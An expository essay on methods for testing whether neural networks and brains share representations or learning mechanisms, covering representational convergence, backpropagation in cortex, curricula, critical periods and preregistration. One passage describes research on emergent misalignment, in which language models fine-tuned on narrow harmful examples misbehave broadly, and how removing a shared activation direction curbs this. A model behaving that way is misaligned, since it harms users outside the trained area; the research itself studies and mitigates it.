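Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both models. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

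Model size can account for part of such a trend. Gröger and colleagues showed that the CKA score of two unrelated representations rises as the number of units per layer grows relative to the number of inputs. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because they have more layers to compare and researchers usually report only the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, found the best score for each shuffle, and counted only the part of the original score that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores.

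Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extended this beyond close neighbours. It compared the shortest network of links connecting all the inputs in each model, and found that more capable models also shared more of these links. It then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a mismatch of about 10% cut a link's weight to 37%, 35–39% of the agreement remained. When a 1% mismatch caused the same cut, less than 6% remained, and the advantage of larger models also shrank.

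A collection of 1,024 images is so sparse that two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, and most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates. In the larger collections, the overlap was still between 0.35 and 0.62 for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models.

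Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language stayed stable when they set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, so that the two grew together. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues found probably concerns broad categories, not fine detail. Koepke and colleagues also compared vision and language models on images with long captions. Agreement between the two kinds of model was 83 to 92% of the agreement among vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by RSA. A researcher could therefore report near-convergence or a large gap from the same models, depending on the measure.

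The link with capability is also less certain than it first seemed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, measuring capability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that recent models did not continue the trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) partly defends the original claim. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and overlap was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 with the detailed captions cut to a tenth of their length, so how clear and informative a caption is seems to matter more than how long it is. Performance in mathematics did not correlate significantly with overlap.

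Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 images from each dataset, so their result also concerns coarse agreement. Current evidence supports the view that models arrange broad categories in similar ways, and that this similarity increases in more capable models, at least for some capabilities. It does not show that their representations match in detail.

### The argument that hard tasks leave few solutions

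*Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 2* (2024) gives a reason to take similar representations more seriously. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two systems that succeed at one are more likely to resemble each other in important respects. They call this the contravariance principle. The colour experiment fits this principle. A network can identify digits by colour or shape when each digit always has its own colour, but it has to use shape when the colours are random.

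*Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that Cao and Yamins did not define difficulty or the number of solutions mathematically, and aims to do so. According to its theorems, for some common types of network, a linear mapping connects any two minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task. If so, we should expect a good linear fit between two networks that have both found such a solution. But the theorems do not guarantee that training finds a minimal solution, and real networks can contain a lot of redundancy, as Méloux and colleagues found even in a very small one.

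The principle supports claims about a shared solution much better than claims about a shared learning rule. If a hard task forces every successful learner towards the same representation, learners with different rules will end up there too. Similar representations are then about as probable without a shared rule as with one, so they provide little evidence for it. Researchers studying the rule have to look for traces of the learning process itself.

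### Looking for backpropagation in the brain

*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traces. A network trained by backpropagation processes an image in two passes. Activity flows forward from the image to the last layer. The computer then measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients.

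The standard version needs backward connections that mirror the forward ones, which brains are not known to have. In 2020, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues described a more plausible version, in which a top-down network carries approximate gradients as neural activity. If the brain learns in this way, recordings of its activity should contain traces of the gradients. Raugel and colleagues derived three signatures:

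1. A model's gradients for an image should linearly predict the brain's response to that image.
2. The match with forward activity should peak before the match with gradients.
3. The match with forward activity should move up the visual hierarchy, and the match with gradients should then move back down it.

They tested these predictions on existing recordings of people looking at natural images. Eight people had seen 10,000 images each during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where brain activity occurs. Four others had seen 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows precisely when it occurs. The main model was DINOv3, which learns from unlabeled images, and they also tested seven other vision models.

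The gradients of all eight models predicted both fMRI and MEG responses. Combining gradients with forward activity gave better predictions than forward activity alone, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. For a fair comparison, Raugel and colleagues used 300 features in both cases, either all from forward activity or half from forward activity and half from gradients.

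In DINOv3's forward pass, shallow layers matched brain activity earlier than deep layers did. The gradients did not show the predicted order in time. Gradients from all layers matched brain activity best at the same moment, which was also when the match for the last layer of the forward pass peaked.

The gradients also matched areas of the cortex in the reverse of the expected order. For forward activity, areas further from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, tended to match deeper layers (a correlation of 0.35). A layer's gradients should match roughly the same area as its forward activity, because that is where the connections have to change. But areas further from V1 tended to match gradients from shallower layers (a correlation of −0.27). Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may share similar content but probably learn it by fundamentally different mechanisms.

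A gradient may predict the brain's response simply because it carries information about the image, which weakens the successful prediction as evidence for backpropagation. For six of the eight models, the error came from comparing the image with text, so the gradients could also carry information about meaning that the forward activity lacked.

This second explanation does not apply to DINOv3, which Raugel and colleagues also trained from scratch without captions. The extra contribution of its gradients rose until step 10,000 and then declined, although the scores for forward activity and for gradients alone kept rising. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the decline reflects a learning signal that fades as the network's error shrinks. That is a plausible account of the network, but the brains of the people recorded did not change as the network trained.

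### The learning rule or one version of it

Raugel and colleagues could not derive a backward sweep from backpropagation alone. They also needed auxiliary assumptions:

- the brain carries errors in a separate top-down stream of activity;
- the people were learning from the images while they looked at them;
- the brain's errors resemble those of the models;
- fMRI and MEG can detect the stream.

A missing sweep is evidence against the combined assumptions that predict it, but does not show which of them is wrong. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings cannot show learning at individual synapses, and that DINOv3 processes still images with no dynamics over time. They do not claim to show that brains cannot implement backpropagation.

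In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) defends a version without a separate stream. In his account, the same neurons represent first a prediction and then the outcome, in a cycle of about 200 milliseconds, and the change in each neuron's activity between the two approximates the gradient. Raugel and colleagues compared gradients with activity at each moment, not with the change between two moments, so their result doesn't directly test this version.

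O'Reilly cites an experiment on pairs of neurons in a dish. The connection strengthened when the experimenters raised the stimulation rate from 25 to 50 pulses per second halfway through a cycle, and weakened when they lowered it from 50 to 25. Constant stimulation at either rate produced no net change. This is good evidence that these connections respond to changes in activity, but it doesn't show that such changes carry a useful error signal through a whole brain, much less that no other current theory is sufficient, as O'Reilly claims.

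An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing backward sweep should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to backpropagation with a separate stream, 20% to O'Reilly's version and 60% to other learning rules. The reader also thinks Raugel and colleagues had a 30% chance of finding no backward sweep if there is a separate stream, and a 90% chance otherwise. After the result, the probability of a separate stream falls to about 8%, while that of O'Reilly's version rises to about 23%. The total for backpropagation falls only from 40% to 31%.

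The result is therefore fairly strong evidence against one version of the rule and weak evidence against the rule in general. Researchers need to test O'Reilly's version separately, for instance by comparing gradients with the change in brain activity from prediction to outcome, and to say beforehand what result would count against it. Otherwise, defenders of backpropagation could answer every negative result by moving to another version.

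## Making the same change in both systems

Two hypothetical learners each estimate a quantity whose true value is 1, starting from 0. On every trial, learner A removes a tenth of its remaining error. Learner B moves towards the target in steps that don't depend on its error and shrink by a tenth each trial: 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. Both have an error of 0.9^*t* after *t* trials, so their learning curves are identical.

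After 20 trials, the error is about 0.12. If an experimenter now changes the true value to 2, A's next step is 0.11 and B's is 0.012. A will learn the new value, but B never will, because its remaining steps add up to only 0.12. Watching the learners for longer without changing the true value could not have distinguished them, because the number of trials would still exactly determine the error, so either could control the step size. Changing the true value distinguishes them because it changes the error without changing the number of trials.

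An intervention separates two explanations only if they predict different responses to it. Pausing both learners for an hour, for example, would be useless, because both explanations predict that the learners will carry on as before.

### What makes two changes matched

A matched intervention is a change that a researcher makes in two systems to act on the same part of their supposed shared mechanism. The researcher can change the systems' experience, learning rules or internal parts.

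| What changes | In a network | In an animal or a person | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Reorder the training examples | Reorder the lessons | Many different mechanisms respond to it |
| Learning rule | Change which error the network reduces | Give a drug that alters how easily connections change | The drug may have other effects |
| Internal parts | Disable or freeze units | Silence neurons with light | The damage may spread to other functions |

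Experience is the easiest thing to change in the same way in both systems, because a person and a network can receive the same examples in the same order. Changing the learning rule or internal parts affects the mechanism more directly. But the researcher first needs some idea of which part of a brain corresponds to which part of a network, and that correspondence is often disputed.

The changes also have to be comparable in size and timing. No formula equates 40 passes through a training set with ten days of a kitten's life, so the experimenter has to align the two by something measurable in both, such as how close the learner is to its final accuracy. It also helps to check that the change had its intended effect in each system. If a drug never reaches the brain, the experimenter can't infer anything about the animal's learning mechanism from its failure to respond.

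Because effect sizes are hard to compare across systems, a predicted pattern is often more useful than a predicted amount. For example, a theory might imply that one change helps more if a certain other change comes first. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a researcher can look for it in both systems without a common unit.

### Necessity, sufficiency and dissociation

Removing a part tests whether a behaviour needs it. *A consistent map in the medial entorhinal cortex supports spatial memory* describes how activity in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation, became more consistent as mice learned to find their way around a virtual environment over ten days. When the researchers used light to disrupt this consistency, the mice became worse at navigating an environment they already knew well, which showed that the link was more than a correlation. Researchers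 can also add a part to test whether it is sufficient, as Olsson and colleagues did when they altered one-layer models to let them form induction heads.

Neither test is enough to compare two systems. A laptop and a phone both stop working without a battery, but they may run different programs. A part can also contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it, if another part takes over when the first fails.

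A dissociation is more informative. Suppose disabling part P impairs task X but not task Y, and disabling part Q impairs Y but not X. General damage cannot explain this pattern, because it would impair both tasks, or at least the harder one, whichever part the experimenter disabled. If the corresponding parts of a second system show the same pattern, the two systems probably divide the work in a similar way.

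Researchers can also make the same change in a learner that lacks the proposed mechanism. If this learner responds like the others, the shared response is weak evidence that the others have it. This control helps estimate how likely the response is without the mechanism, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

### Curricula as probes of learning rules

A curriculum is a planned order of lessons. Kepple, Engelken and Rajan (2022), in *Curriculum Learning as a Tool to Uncover Learning Principles in the Brain*, tested whether learners' responses to different curricula could reveal how they learn. They simulated a task in which a mouse runs down a corridor, sees cues on its left and right, and must turn towards the side with more cues. One version had a long stream of cues, and the other had a short stream followed by a half-second delay.

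The learners were recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another and so carry information over time. All of them learned by backpropagation, but one group reduced only the error in its final answer. The other also had to keep a running count of the difference between left and right, and reduced the error in that count too. Each curriculum began with an easy version of the task and made it harder whenever the network got 75% of a test set right.

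After training, the two groups' internal activity looked the same. In every successful network, two dimensions captured at least 90% of the variation in activity, and the main one tracked the difference between left and right. But the groups differed in how many weight updates they needed to complete each curriculum, up to a limit of 500. The table gives the medians.

| Task | Curriculum | Answer error only | Answer and running-count error |
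|---|---|---|---|
| Long stream | None | 325 | 200 |
| Long stream | Stream gradually lengthens | 190 | No significant benefit |
| Long stream | Left–right difference gradually shrinks | 134 | No significant benefit |
| Delay | None | All failed | All failed |
| Delay | Delay gradually lengthens | 154 | 150 |
| Delay | Left–right difference gradually shrinks | No benefit | 226 |

The curriculum with a shrinking difference helped only the first group on the long stream and only the second group on the delay task, so the groups differ in more than speed or overall ability. A simple classifier identified the group in over 90% of samples using completion times from 20 networks per curriculum, but it could not identify the group from the trained networks' internal states.

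This method is promising for the question that Raugel and colleagues tried to answer from recordings of trained brains. So far it has worked only in simulation, where the classifier chose between only two candidates. A laboratory would also need many animals, including some trained without a curriculum, which may never learn the task. Kepple and colleagues note that researchers almost always train laboratory animals in stages but publish almost no data on how long each sequence takes.

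### Gradual exceptions in people and networks

Rubruck and colleagues used a curriculum to test a theory of why learners get stuck on simple rules. A network that starts with small weights first learns the single feature that explains most of the answers, and its internal activity comes to represent little else. The other features then produce almost no activity, so their gradients are weak and the network has difficulty recovering them. According to the theory, people face a similar difficulty, and a curriculum that introduces exceptions gradually helps both people and networks overcome it.

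The first experiment paired each person with a network. Introducing exceptions gradually helped both, but starting with many exceptions and ending with none hurt both. After this reverse order, only 19.4% of people and 29.2% of networks followed the rule and its exceptions. When the mix of bugs stayed constant, people and networks also did worse than chance on the exceptions early in training, as expected of a learner that applies the rule to every bug.

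The researchers compared how often people and networks used each strategy, and found an average gap of 0.091 when both had the same curriculum. When they reassigned the networks to curricula at random 5,000 times, the gap averaged 0.120 and was never as small as 0.091. The curricula therefore affected people and networks in similar ways, but most of the resemblance between them did not depend on which curriculum they had.

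The second experiment tested whether gradual exceptions help most when the learner has neglected more features, as they should if they work by reopening those features. A new group of 1,027 people, again with one network each, first learned to classify a different set of bugs. Some needed only one feature to do this, while others needed two because whether a bug was good or bad depended on how the two features combined. Everyone then learned the original task, with either gradual exceptions or a constant mix.

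In the networks, the researchers measured how far activity had collapsed with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ *λ*ᵢ)² / Σ *λ*ᵢ²

Here *λ*ᵢ is the variance of the activity along the *i*-th independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and 3 if three directions share it equally. It was 1.09 after one-feature pretraining and 2.93 after two-feature pretraining, so the pretraining had worked as intended.

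The predicted interaction appeared in both people and networks. The table also includes a control in which the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer and trained only the output.

| Pretraining | People following the rule and exceptions by the last block, constant mix → gradual | Benefit on exceptions, ordinary networks | Benefit on exceptions, frozen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 41.7% → 78.8% | 5.1 points | 11.1 points |
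| Two features | 51.4% → 73.4% | 1.8 points | 11.3 points |

This agreement is better evidence than the similar learning curves in the first experiment. The researchers kept the learning rate and internal noise fitted to the first experiment and refitted only the rate of random error, once for each phase, so they could not have tuned the networks to produce the interaction seen in people. They could still have chosen which prediction to emphasise, and the paper does not mention registering this one in advance.

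The human result is also fairly modest. The interaction in test accuracy had a p-value of 0.02. The data came from five sessions, and Rubruck and colleagues changed the attention checks, feedback and payment after the third. They fixed the sample size before each session but do not give a rule for how many sessions to run. If researchers can add sessions after seeing the results, a p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence than it would be if the number of sessions were fixed in advance.

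In the first experiment, gradual exceptions made people more accurate on the ordinary bugs that fit the rule, but made networks 2.4 percentage points less accurate. The networks' loss disappeared when the researchers gave every network the same balanced block of trials at the end, which suggests that the networks had partly forgotten the rule while practising exceptions. The networks still showed no gain like people's, however. Rubruck and colleagues suggest that a more realistic model would need something like the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps people learn exceptions.

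### What the frozen layer rules out

Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer to remove the proposed mechanism. Pretraining cannot compress activity in a frozen layer, so the layer's participation ratio was 3.36 after either kind of pretraining. The interaction disappeared, and they conclude that it depends on a representation that earlier learning has compressed.

But the frozen networks also had starting weights 100 times as large as those of the ordinary networks, because otherwise the noise would have obscured the signal. Networks with large starting weights tend to change their features less even without freezing. A control with large starting weights and a trainable hidden layer would show how much the freezing and the larger weights each contributed.

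A more serious problem is that the frozen networks still benefited from gradual exceptions, more than twice as much as the ordinary networks did. Their hidden layer could not expand to recover neglected features, so the curriculum can help without such an expansion. The experiment supports compression as the reason pretraining changes the benefit, but not as the reason the benefit exists.

Nobody can freeze part of a person's brain in this way. Rubruck and colleagues inferred what people were attending to from their reaction times, and did not record brain activity. If people respond more slowly when a feature changes from one bug to the next, they are probably paying attention to that feature. People who attended most selectively to the relevant feature by the end of one-feature pretraining later benefited more from gradual exceptions (p = 0.015).

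Selective attention could produce the same interaction without a collapsed representation. Someone who has just learned a one-feature rule may simply expect another one, and so attend to one feature and resist the exceptions. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling people before the second task that several features might matter. The instruction should largely remove such an expectation, but a collapsed representation should take longer to undo.

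Suppose the probability of observing the interaction is 0.8 if people and networks share the mechanism and 0.4 if they do not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so observing the interaction raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 20%, for example, to 33%. Ruling out the rival explanation would lower the 0.4 and make the same result stronger evidence for a shared mechanism.

### Teaching mice half of a task

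In the study of people, the network and human experiments followed the same design throughout. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics in the medial entorhinal cortex* (Bowler, Azhar and colleagues, 2025) instead used networks to predict how unusual early training would affect mice.

The mice smelled an odour twice, for either two or five seconds each time. If the durations differed, licking after the second odour earned water. If both were short, the mouse had to refrain from licking. Mice need a lot of preparation for this task, and normally begin with both kinds of rewarded trial, short–long and long–short. Recurrent networks also did well after this preparation. Networks that began with only short–long trials did no better than those with no preparation, because they learned to respond after any long cue.

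The researchers then prepared four mice with short–long trials only and compared them with 16 that had the usual preparation. After eight days on the full task, the four performed significantly worse. They made the same kind of error as the networks. They still licked after the long odour, which is too early on long–short trials but gives the right result on the other three-quarters.

The preparation was well matched, but the timing of surgery differed. The four mice had surgery to implant recording probes just before they began the full task, whereas mice with the usual preparation had it only after they were more than 70% correct. The surgery might therefore have slowed the four down, but it would not obviously have produced this particular error, so it is a poor explanation of the whole result.

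The difference in timing is a bigger problem for the brain recordings. In networks with the usual preparation, a decoder trained to read elapsed time from one type of trial also worked on the others. In mice, decoding across trial types worked less well after short–long preparation than in the other mice, as expected from the networks. But the researchers recorded the short–long mice while they were still struggling with the task and the other mice after they had become proficient, so the difference in decoding may reflect skill as well as preparation.

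Bowler and colleagues also tested three experienced mice on new types of trial without reward: two long odours, two medium ones of 3.5 seconds, and a single odour of ten seconds. Both the networks and the mice responded to all three types. The single odour is the most interesting case, since the mice had always trained with two. However, any learner that responds once an odour has lasted long enough would do the same. The result supports a shared strategy, but it doesn't show that the mice share the detailed dynamics that the researchers found in their networks.

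It also reveals little about a shared learning rule, because the networks learned by backpropagation and Bowler and colleagues say they did not try to use a biologically plausible rule. Their simulations suggest a riskier test. Networks trained first on only long–short trials split into two groups, one that mastered the full task and one that failed. If mice trained this way also split, the split would be harder to explain by a general difference between good and bad preparation.

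### When most learners respond alike

Two systems can also respond to a change in the same way because almost any learner would. Sensitive periods are a good example. A kitten that has one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye, but covering the eye later does much less harm. The usual explanation is that biochemical changes make the brain less plastic with age.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar pattern in networks that had no such biochemistry. They blurred the training images, then trained the network on sharp ones for another 160 epochs, or passes through the training set. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained without blur. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm when it began around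 epoch 30, and little or none late in training. The graph of this sensitivity resembled one from kittens that had an eye covered for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

The resemblance extended to other changes. Turning the images upside down had no lasting effect, and adult humans also adapt to inverted vision. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues compare this with animals reared in darkness, which have a longer sensitive period and suffer milder effects. These details make the analogy more specific, but the last one may have a very broad explanation, which is that a learner trained on blurred images learns that fine detail does not exist, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

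The two interventions were not closely matched, because the blur affected the network's whole input and the kittens lost the use of only one eye. Covering one eye does more damage than covering both, which suggests that the eyes compete. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) comes closer to the kitten experiment by using networks with two input pathways. Blurring the input to one pathway early in training permanently reduced the network's ability to combine the two, especially in deeper networks.

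Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, then removed nearly everything that might have explained the effect. Their networks had two pathways and could compute only linear functions. The simplest case extends the two-weight network described earlier. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two pathways, and the task requires them to add up to *s*, then

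d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a* − *b*)

d*b*/d*t* = 2*b*(*s* − *a* − *b*)

Both pathways grow at the same proportional rate, so their ratio stays fixed. With *s* = 1 and both starting at 0.001, each ends at 0.5. If the experimenter instead stops *b* from learning until *a* has reached 0.5, the ratio becomes 500 to 1 and stays there when *b* starts learning again, so *b* ends at about 0.002. Blocking *b* after the network has learned the task has no effect, because there is no error left for either pathway to correct. In networks with more than two layers, the stronger pathway grows proportionally faster, which widens the gap.

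Kleinman and colleagues also reproduced a more surprising result, from an experiment that Rainer Guillery published in 1972. Guillery covered one eye of an animal and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The covered eye later took over only the region that the damaged eye could not see. When Kleinman's group blocked one pathway of their network and permanently removed one feature from the other, the blocked pathway later learned only that feature.

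These experiments show that a sensitive period does not require biochemical ageing. Kleinman and colleagues suggest that such periods are fundamental to learning in deep systems, including biological ones. That may be right, but competition between pathways is so simple that very different learners could show it, just as very different systems can follow the same S-shaped curve. Competition is also not the only cause of sensitive periods in animals. In 1998, Takao Hensch and colleagues found that covering an eye had little effect on mice that lacked an enzyme for making GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. A drug that strengthens inhibition restored the usual effect, and a linear network has no counterpart to this intervention.

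Even networks may have more than one kind of sensitive period. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes the effect in linear networks to one half of the network compensating for a defect in the other, and distinguishes this from cases in which a whole network becomes harder to train. The original experiment with blurred images used a network with a single pathway, so competition between two input pathways cannot explain its result.

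### Carrying a fix from one model to another

A researcher can also find an intervention in one system and apply it unchanged to another. This is a demanding test for two networks, since their units do not normally correspond. This approach has worked for emergent misalignment, in which a language model is fine-tuned (trained a little further) on harmful examples in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, and then misbehaves in unrelated conversations.

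Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), compared the internal activity of a misaligned model during aligned and misaligned answers. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's activity space. They then removed this direction from the activity of other misaligned models, including some that had learned from different harmful examples. If *h* is the activity and *d* is a direction of length 1, the operation is

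*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

The other models misbehaved much less. This is stronger evidence than a high similarity score because it shows that the direction affects what those models do. The researchers also did not have to fit a separate direction to each model.

But all these models came from the same base model, which explains much of the result. Fine-tuning changes a model relatively little, so the copies inherit most of their weights and use nearly the same directions to represent the same things. If two models were trained from different random starting weights, a direction from one would not normally represent the same thing in the other. The base model may also have already had a representation of harmful or irresponsible behaviour that each fine-tuning run made more active. In that case, the copies would share a mechanism because they inherited it from the base model.

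Where the shared mechanism came from matters a great deal for a claim about language models in general, though not for repairing a copy of the same base model. Testing the general claim would require misaligned models built from unrelated base models and a map between their activity spaces. The researcher would have to fit the map on ordinary text, without any misaligned answers, because a flexible map fitted to the desired result could produce a match even if the models shared no mechanism.

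*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for the parts that produce these directions. It takes the output of each attention head in a fine-tuned model, puts it into the base model, and measures how far this moves the base model's activity in the misaligned direction. Three of the five head locations with the largest effects were the same in every fine-tuned model. This overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the common base model could again explain it, because some heads may strongly influence later layers after any fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure on harmlessly fine-tuned copies would help test this explanation. If the same heads had the largest effects there too, the overlap would reflect the base model's structure rather than anything specific to misalignment.

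## Stating predictions and failure outcomes in advance

A researcher who makes the same change in two systems can nearly always find some measure on which they respond alike, and can adjust the theory if a prediction fails. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026), a study of simulated networks, openly reports two failed predictions. Von Economo neurons are large cells found in only a few regions of the brain. The paper's account of how they help learning implied that removing them would shrink the gradients at certain connections, but the gradients were larger without them. A second measurement was supposed to predict which networks would fail, but it was the same for all 25. The paper interprets both results as consistent with its broader framework. That interpretation may be right, but measuring the gradients cannot test the framework if both larger and smaller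 gradients fit it.

The usual remedy is preregistration. Before seeing the results, the researcher writes down the predictions, the planned analysis and the failure outcomes, meaning results that would count against the claim. The researcher then posts a dated copy where other people can read it.

### What to fix beforehand

Bowler and colleagues' work on mice suggests a test that would suit stating predictions in advance. A researcher might expect mice that start with only long–short trials to split into two groups, as the simulated networks did. That researcher could register the following plan.

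| What to fix | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Level of mechanism | Early training steers both learners into one of two strategies. The claim does not cover the learning rule. |
| Intervention | Mice and networks begin with long–short trials only, then move to the full task. |
| Prediction | Accuracy on the full task falls into two separate clusters in both. |
| Rival's prediction | One-sided preparation merely slows learning, so accuracy forms a single, lower cluster. |
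| Analysis | The number of mice, the day of the test, the reasons for excluding a mouse and the statistical test for two clusters. |
| Failure outcome | A single cluster, among mice that had mastered the long–short trials. |

Stating the first entry in advance keeps researchers from later falling back on a vaguer claim, such as that early training affects both learners. The rival explanation's prediction shows whether the experiment can distinguish the two explanations. The failure outcome has a condition attached because a mouse that never learned the long–short trials has not really undergone the intervention.

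The number of mice also matters. Bowler and colleagues used four for their short–long preparation, which would be too few here. If each mouse is equally likely to end up in either group, all four will land in the same group one time in eight. With 12 mice, that happens about once in 2,000 times. A researcher who doesn't fix the number in advance could also keep adding mice until two clusters seem to appear.

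Some theories cannot predict how large an effect will be in an animal, but they may still predict its direction, or the order of several effects. An order can be hard to predict correctly by chance. For example, a random ranking of five curricula by how much they help would match the observed ranking only once in 120 times.

When a theory does predict the size of an effect, researchers can set a threshold in advance. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), which tests a network as a model of early word learning, required accuracy at least 15 percentage points above chance and at least 10 points above a scrambled control. For convenience, the paper used a different statistical method from the one registered, but it discloses the change and reports that both methods give the same conclusions.

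Adding a second condition to a prediction can show that a success is only partial. One rule in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), which compares networks with human brain recordings, required a difference in the predicted direction in all five seeds and a rank correlation of at least 0.6. The difference appeared in every seed, but the correlation was 0.27, so the paper lists the prediction as a failure. If the rule had required only the difference, the prediction would have passed.

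### Why the order of events can matter

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating one, that is, being built to fit a result already known. Extra credit for prediction may seem odd, because the logical relation between a theory and a result does not depend on which came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute back to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell thought that successful predictions carried special weight and John Stuart Mill replied that they impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, theories that make predictions usually had other support to begin with, and that support justifies the extra confidence in them.

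Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a middle position. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Annie Accommodator sees all of it before proposing a theory, while Penny Predictor proposes hers after seeing only the first part and then predicts the rest accurately. Real data contain random errors, and a theory that fits the data too closely also fits some of those errors, so it will do worse on new data. Annie may have made this mistake, but Penny cannot have fitted errors in the data she predicted, because she had not yet seen them.

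If we can inspect both theories, we may not need to know who predicted what, because we can score each theory for fit and simplicity. Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. A model with two parameters and a log probability of −50 scores −52, while one with seven parameters and a log probability of −47 scores −54. The first model fits the data worse but should predict new data better. When we cannot do this calculation, we can use Penny's success as indirect evidence that she did not overfit.

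Comparisons between learners usually fall into this second category. An experimenter can choose which measure of performance to report, how to match days of a mouse's life with passes through a training set, and which trials to leave out. These choices act like adjustable parameters, but readers cannot count the ones that go unreported. If a researcher tries 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of agreeing by luck, the chance that at least one agrees is 64%. A registration limits these choices, or at least reveals how many the researcher made.

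### Risky predictions

Karl Popper argued that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. The psychologist Paul Meehl developed this idea in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), using an imaginary theory of the climate. If the theory predicts only that it will rain at some point in April, nobody will be impressed when it does. A correct prediction that it will rain on exactly seven days might attract some interest. If the theory correctly predicts which seven days, it deserves to be taken seriously.

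Meehl thought psychologists relied far too much on predictions of the first kind. In his field, nearly everything correlates slightly with everything else, so with enough data a theory that predicts only the direction of a difference will be right about half the time, even if it has no merit. He proposed an index of how much a result supports a theory:

support = (1 − *D*/*S*) × (1 − *I*/*S*)

*S* is the range of results that were plausible beforehand, *I* is the part of that range the theory allows, and *D* is the distance by which the result misses the allowed part. Suppose a change in training could plausibly alter accuracy by −20 to +20 points, so that *S* is 40, and accuracy then rises by 13 points. A theory that predicted some improvement scores 0.5, because it allowed half the range. A theory that predicted an improvement of 8 to 12 points scores 0.88, even though it missed by one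 point. Meehl thought that a near miss on a risky prediction can support a theory more than a success on a vague one.

A registration can include a separate category for near misses. *LawKAN* (2026), a study of a new type of network layer, logged 130 predictions before running the experiments. The result met the threshold for 83 of them, and for another 14 the effect was in the predicted direction but too small. The paper counts 29 predictions as refuted and gives no verdict on the remaining four.

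Bayes' theorem quantifies risk. In the earlier example, a reader gives a shared mechanism a probability of 0.2, and gives a result a probability of 0.6 if the mechanism is shared and 0.05 if it is not. The result would raise the reader's probability of a shared mechanism to 0.75.

If the result does not occur, the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.84 ≈ 0.10

By comparison, matching learning curves raised the same starting probability only to 0.27 in the earlier example. But a risky prediction will probably fail, and this reader should expect the predicted result only 16% of the time.

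The calculation assumes that the researcher named one result and would have accepted no other. Suppose instead that the researcher would have accepted any of ten results, including the original one, and that each has an independent 5% chance of occurring without a shared mechanism. If a shared mechanism makes only the original result more likely, the chance that at least one of the ten occurs is 40% without a shared mechanism and 75% with one. A reader who learns only that at least one occurred should therefore raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.2 to about 0.32. To raise it to 0.75, the reader has to know that the researcher chose the result beforehand or see all ten outcomes.

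### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a related account that does not use prior probabilities. In her account, a claim passes a severe test when it passes a test it would very probably have failed if it were false. Comparing learning curves is not a severe test of a shared mechanism, because learners with different mechanisms often produce matching curves.

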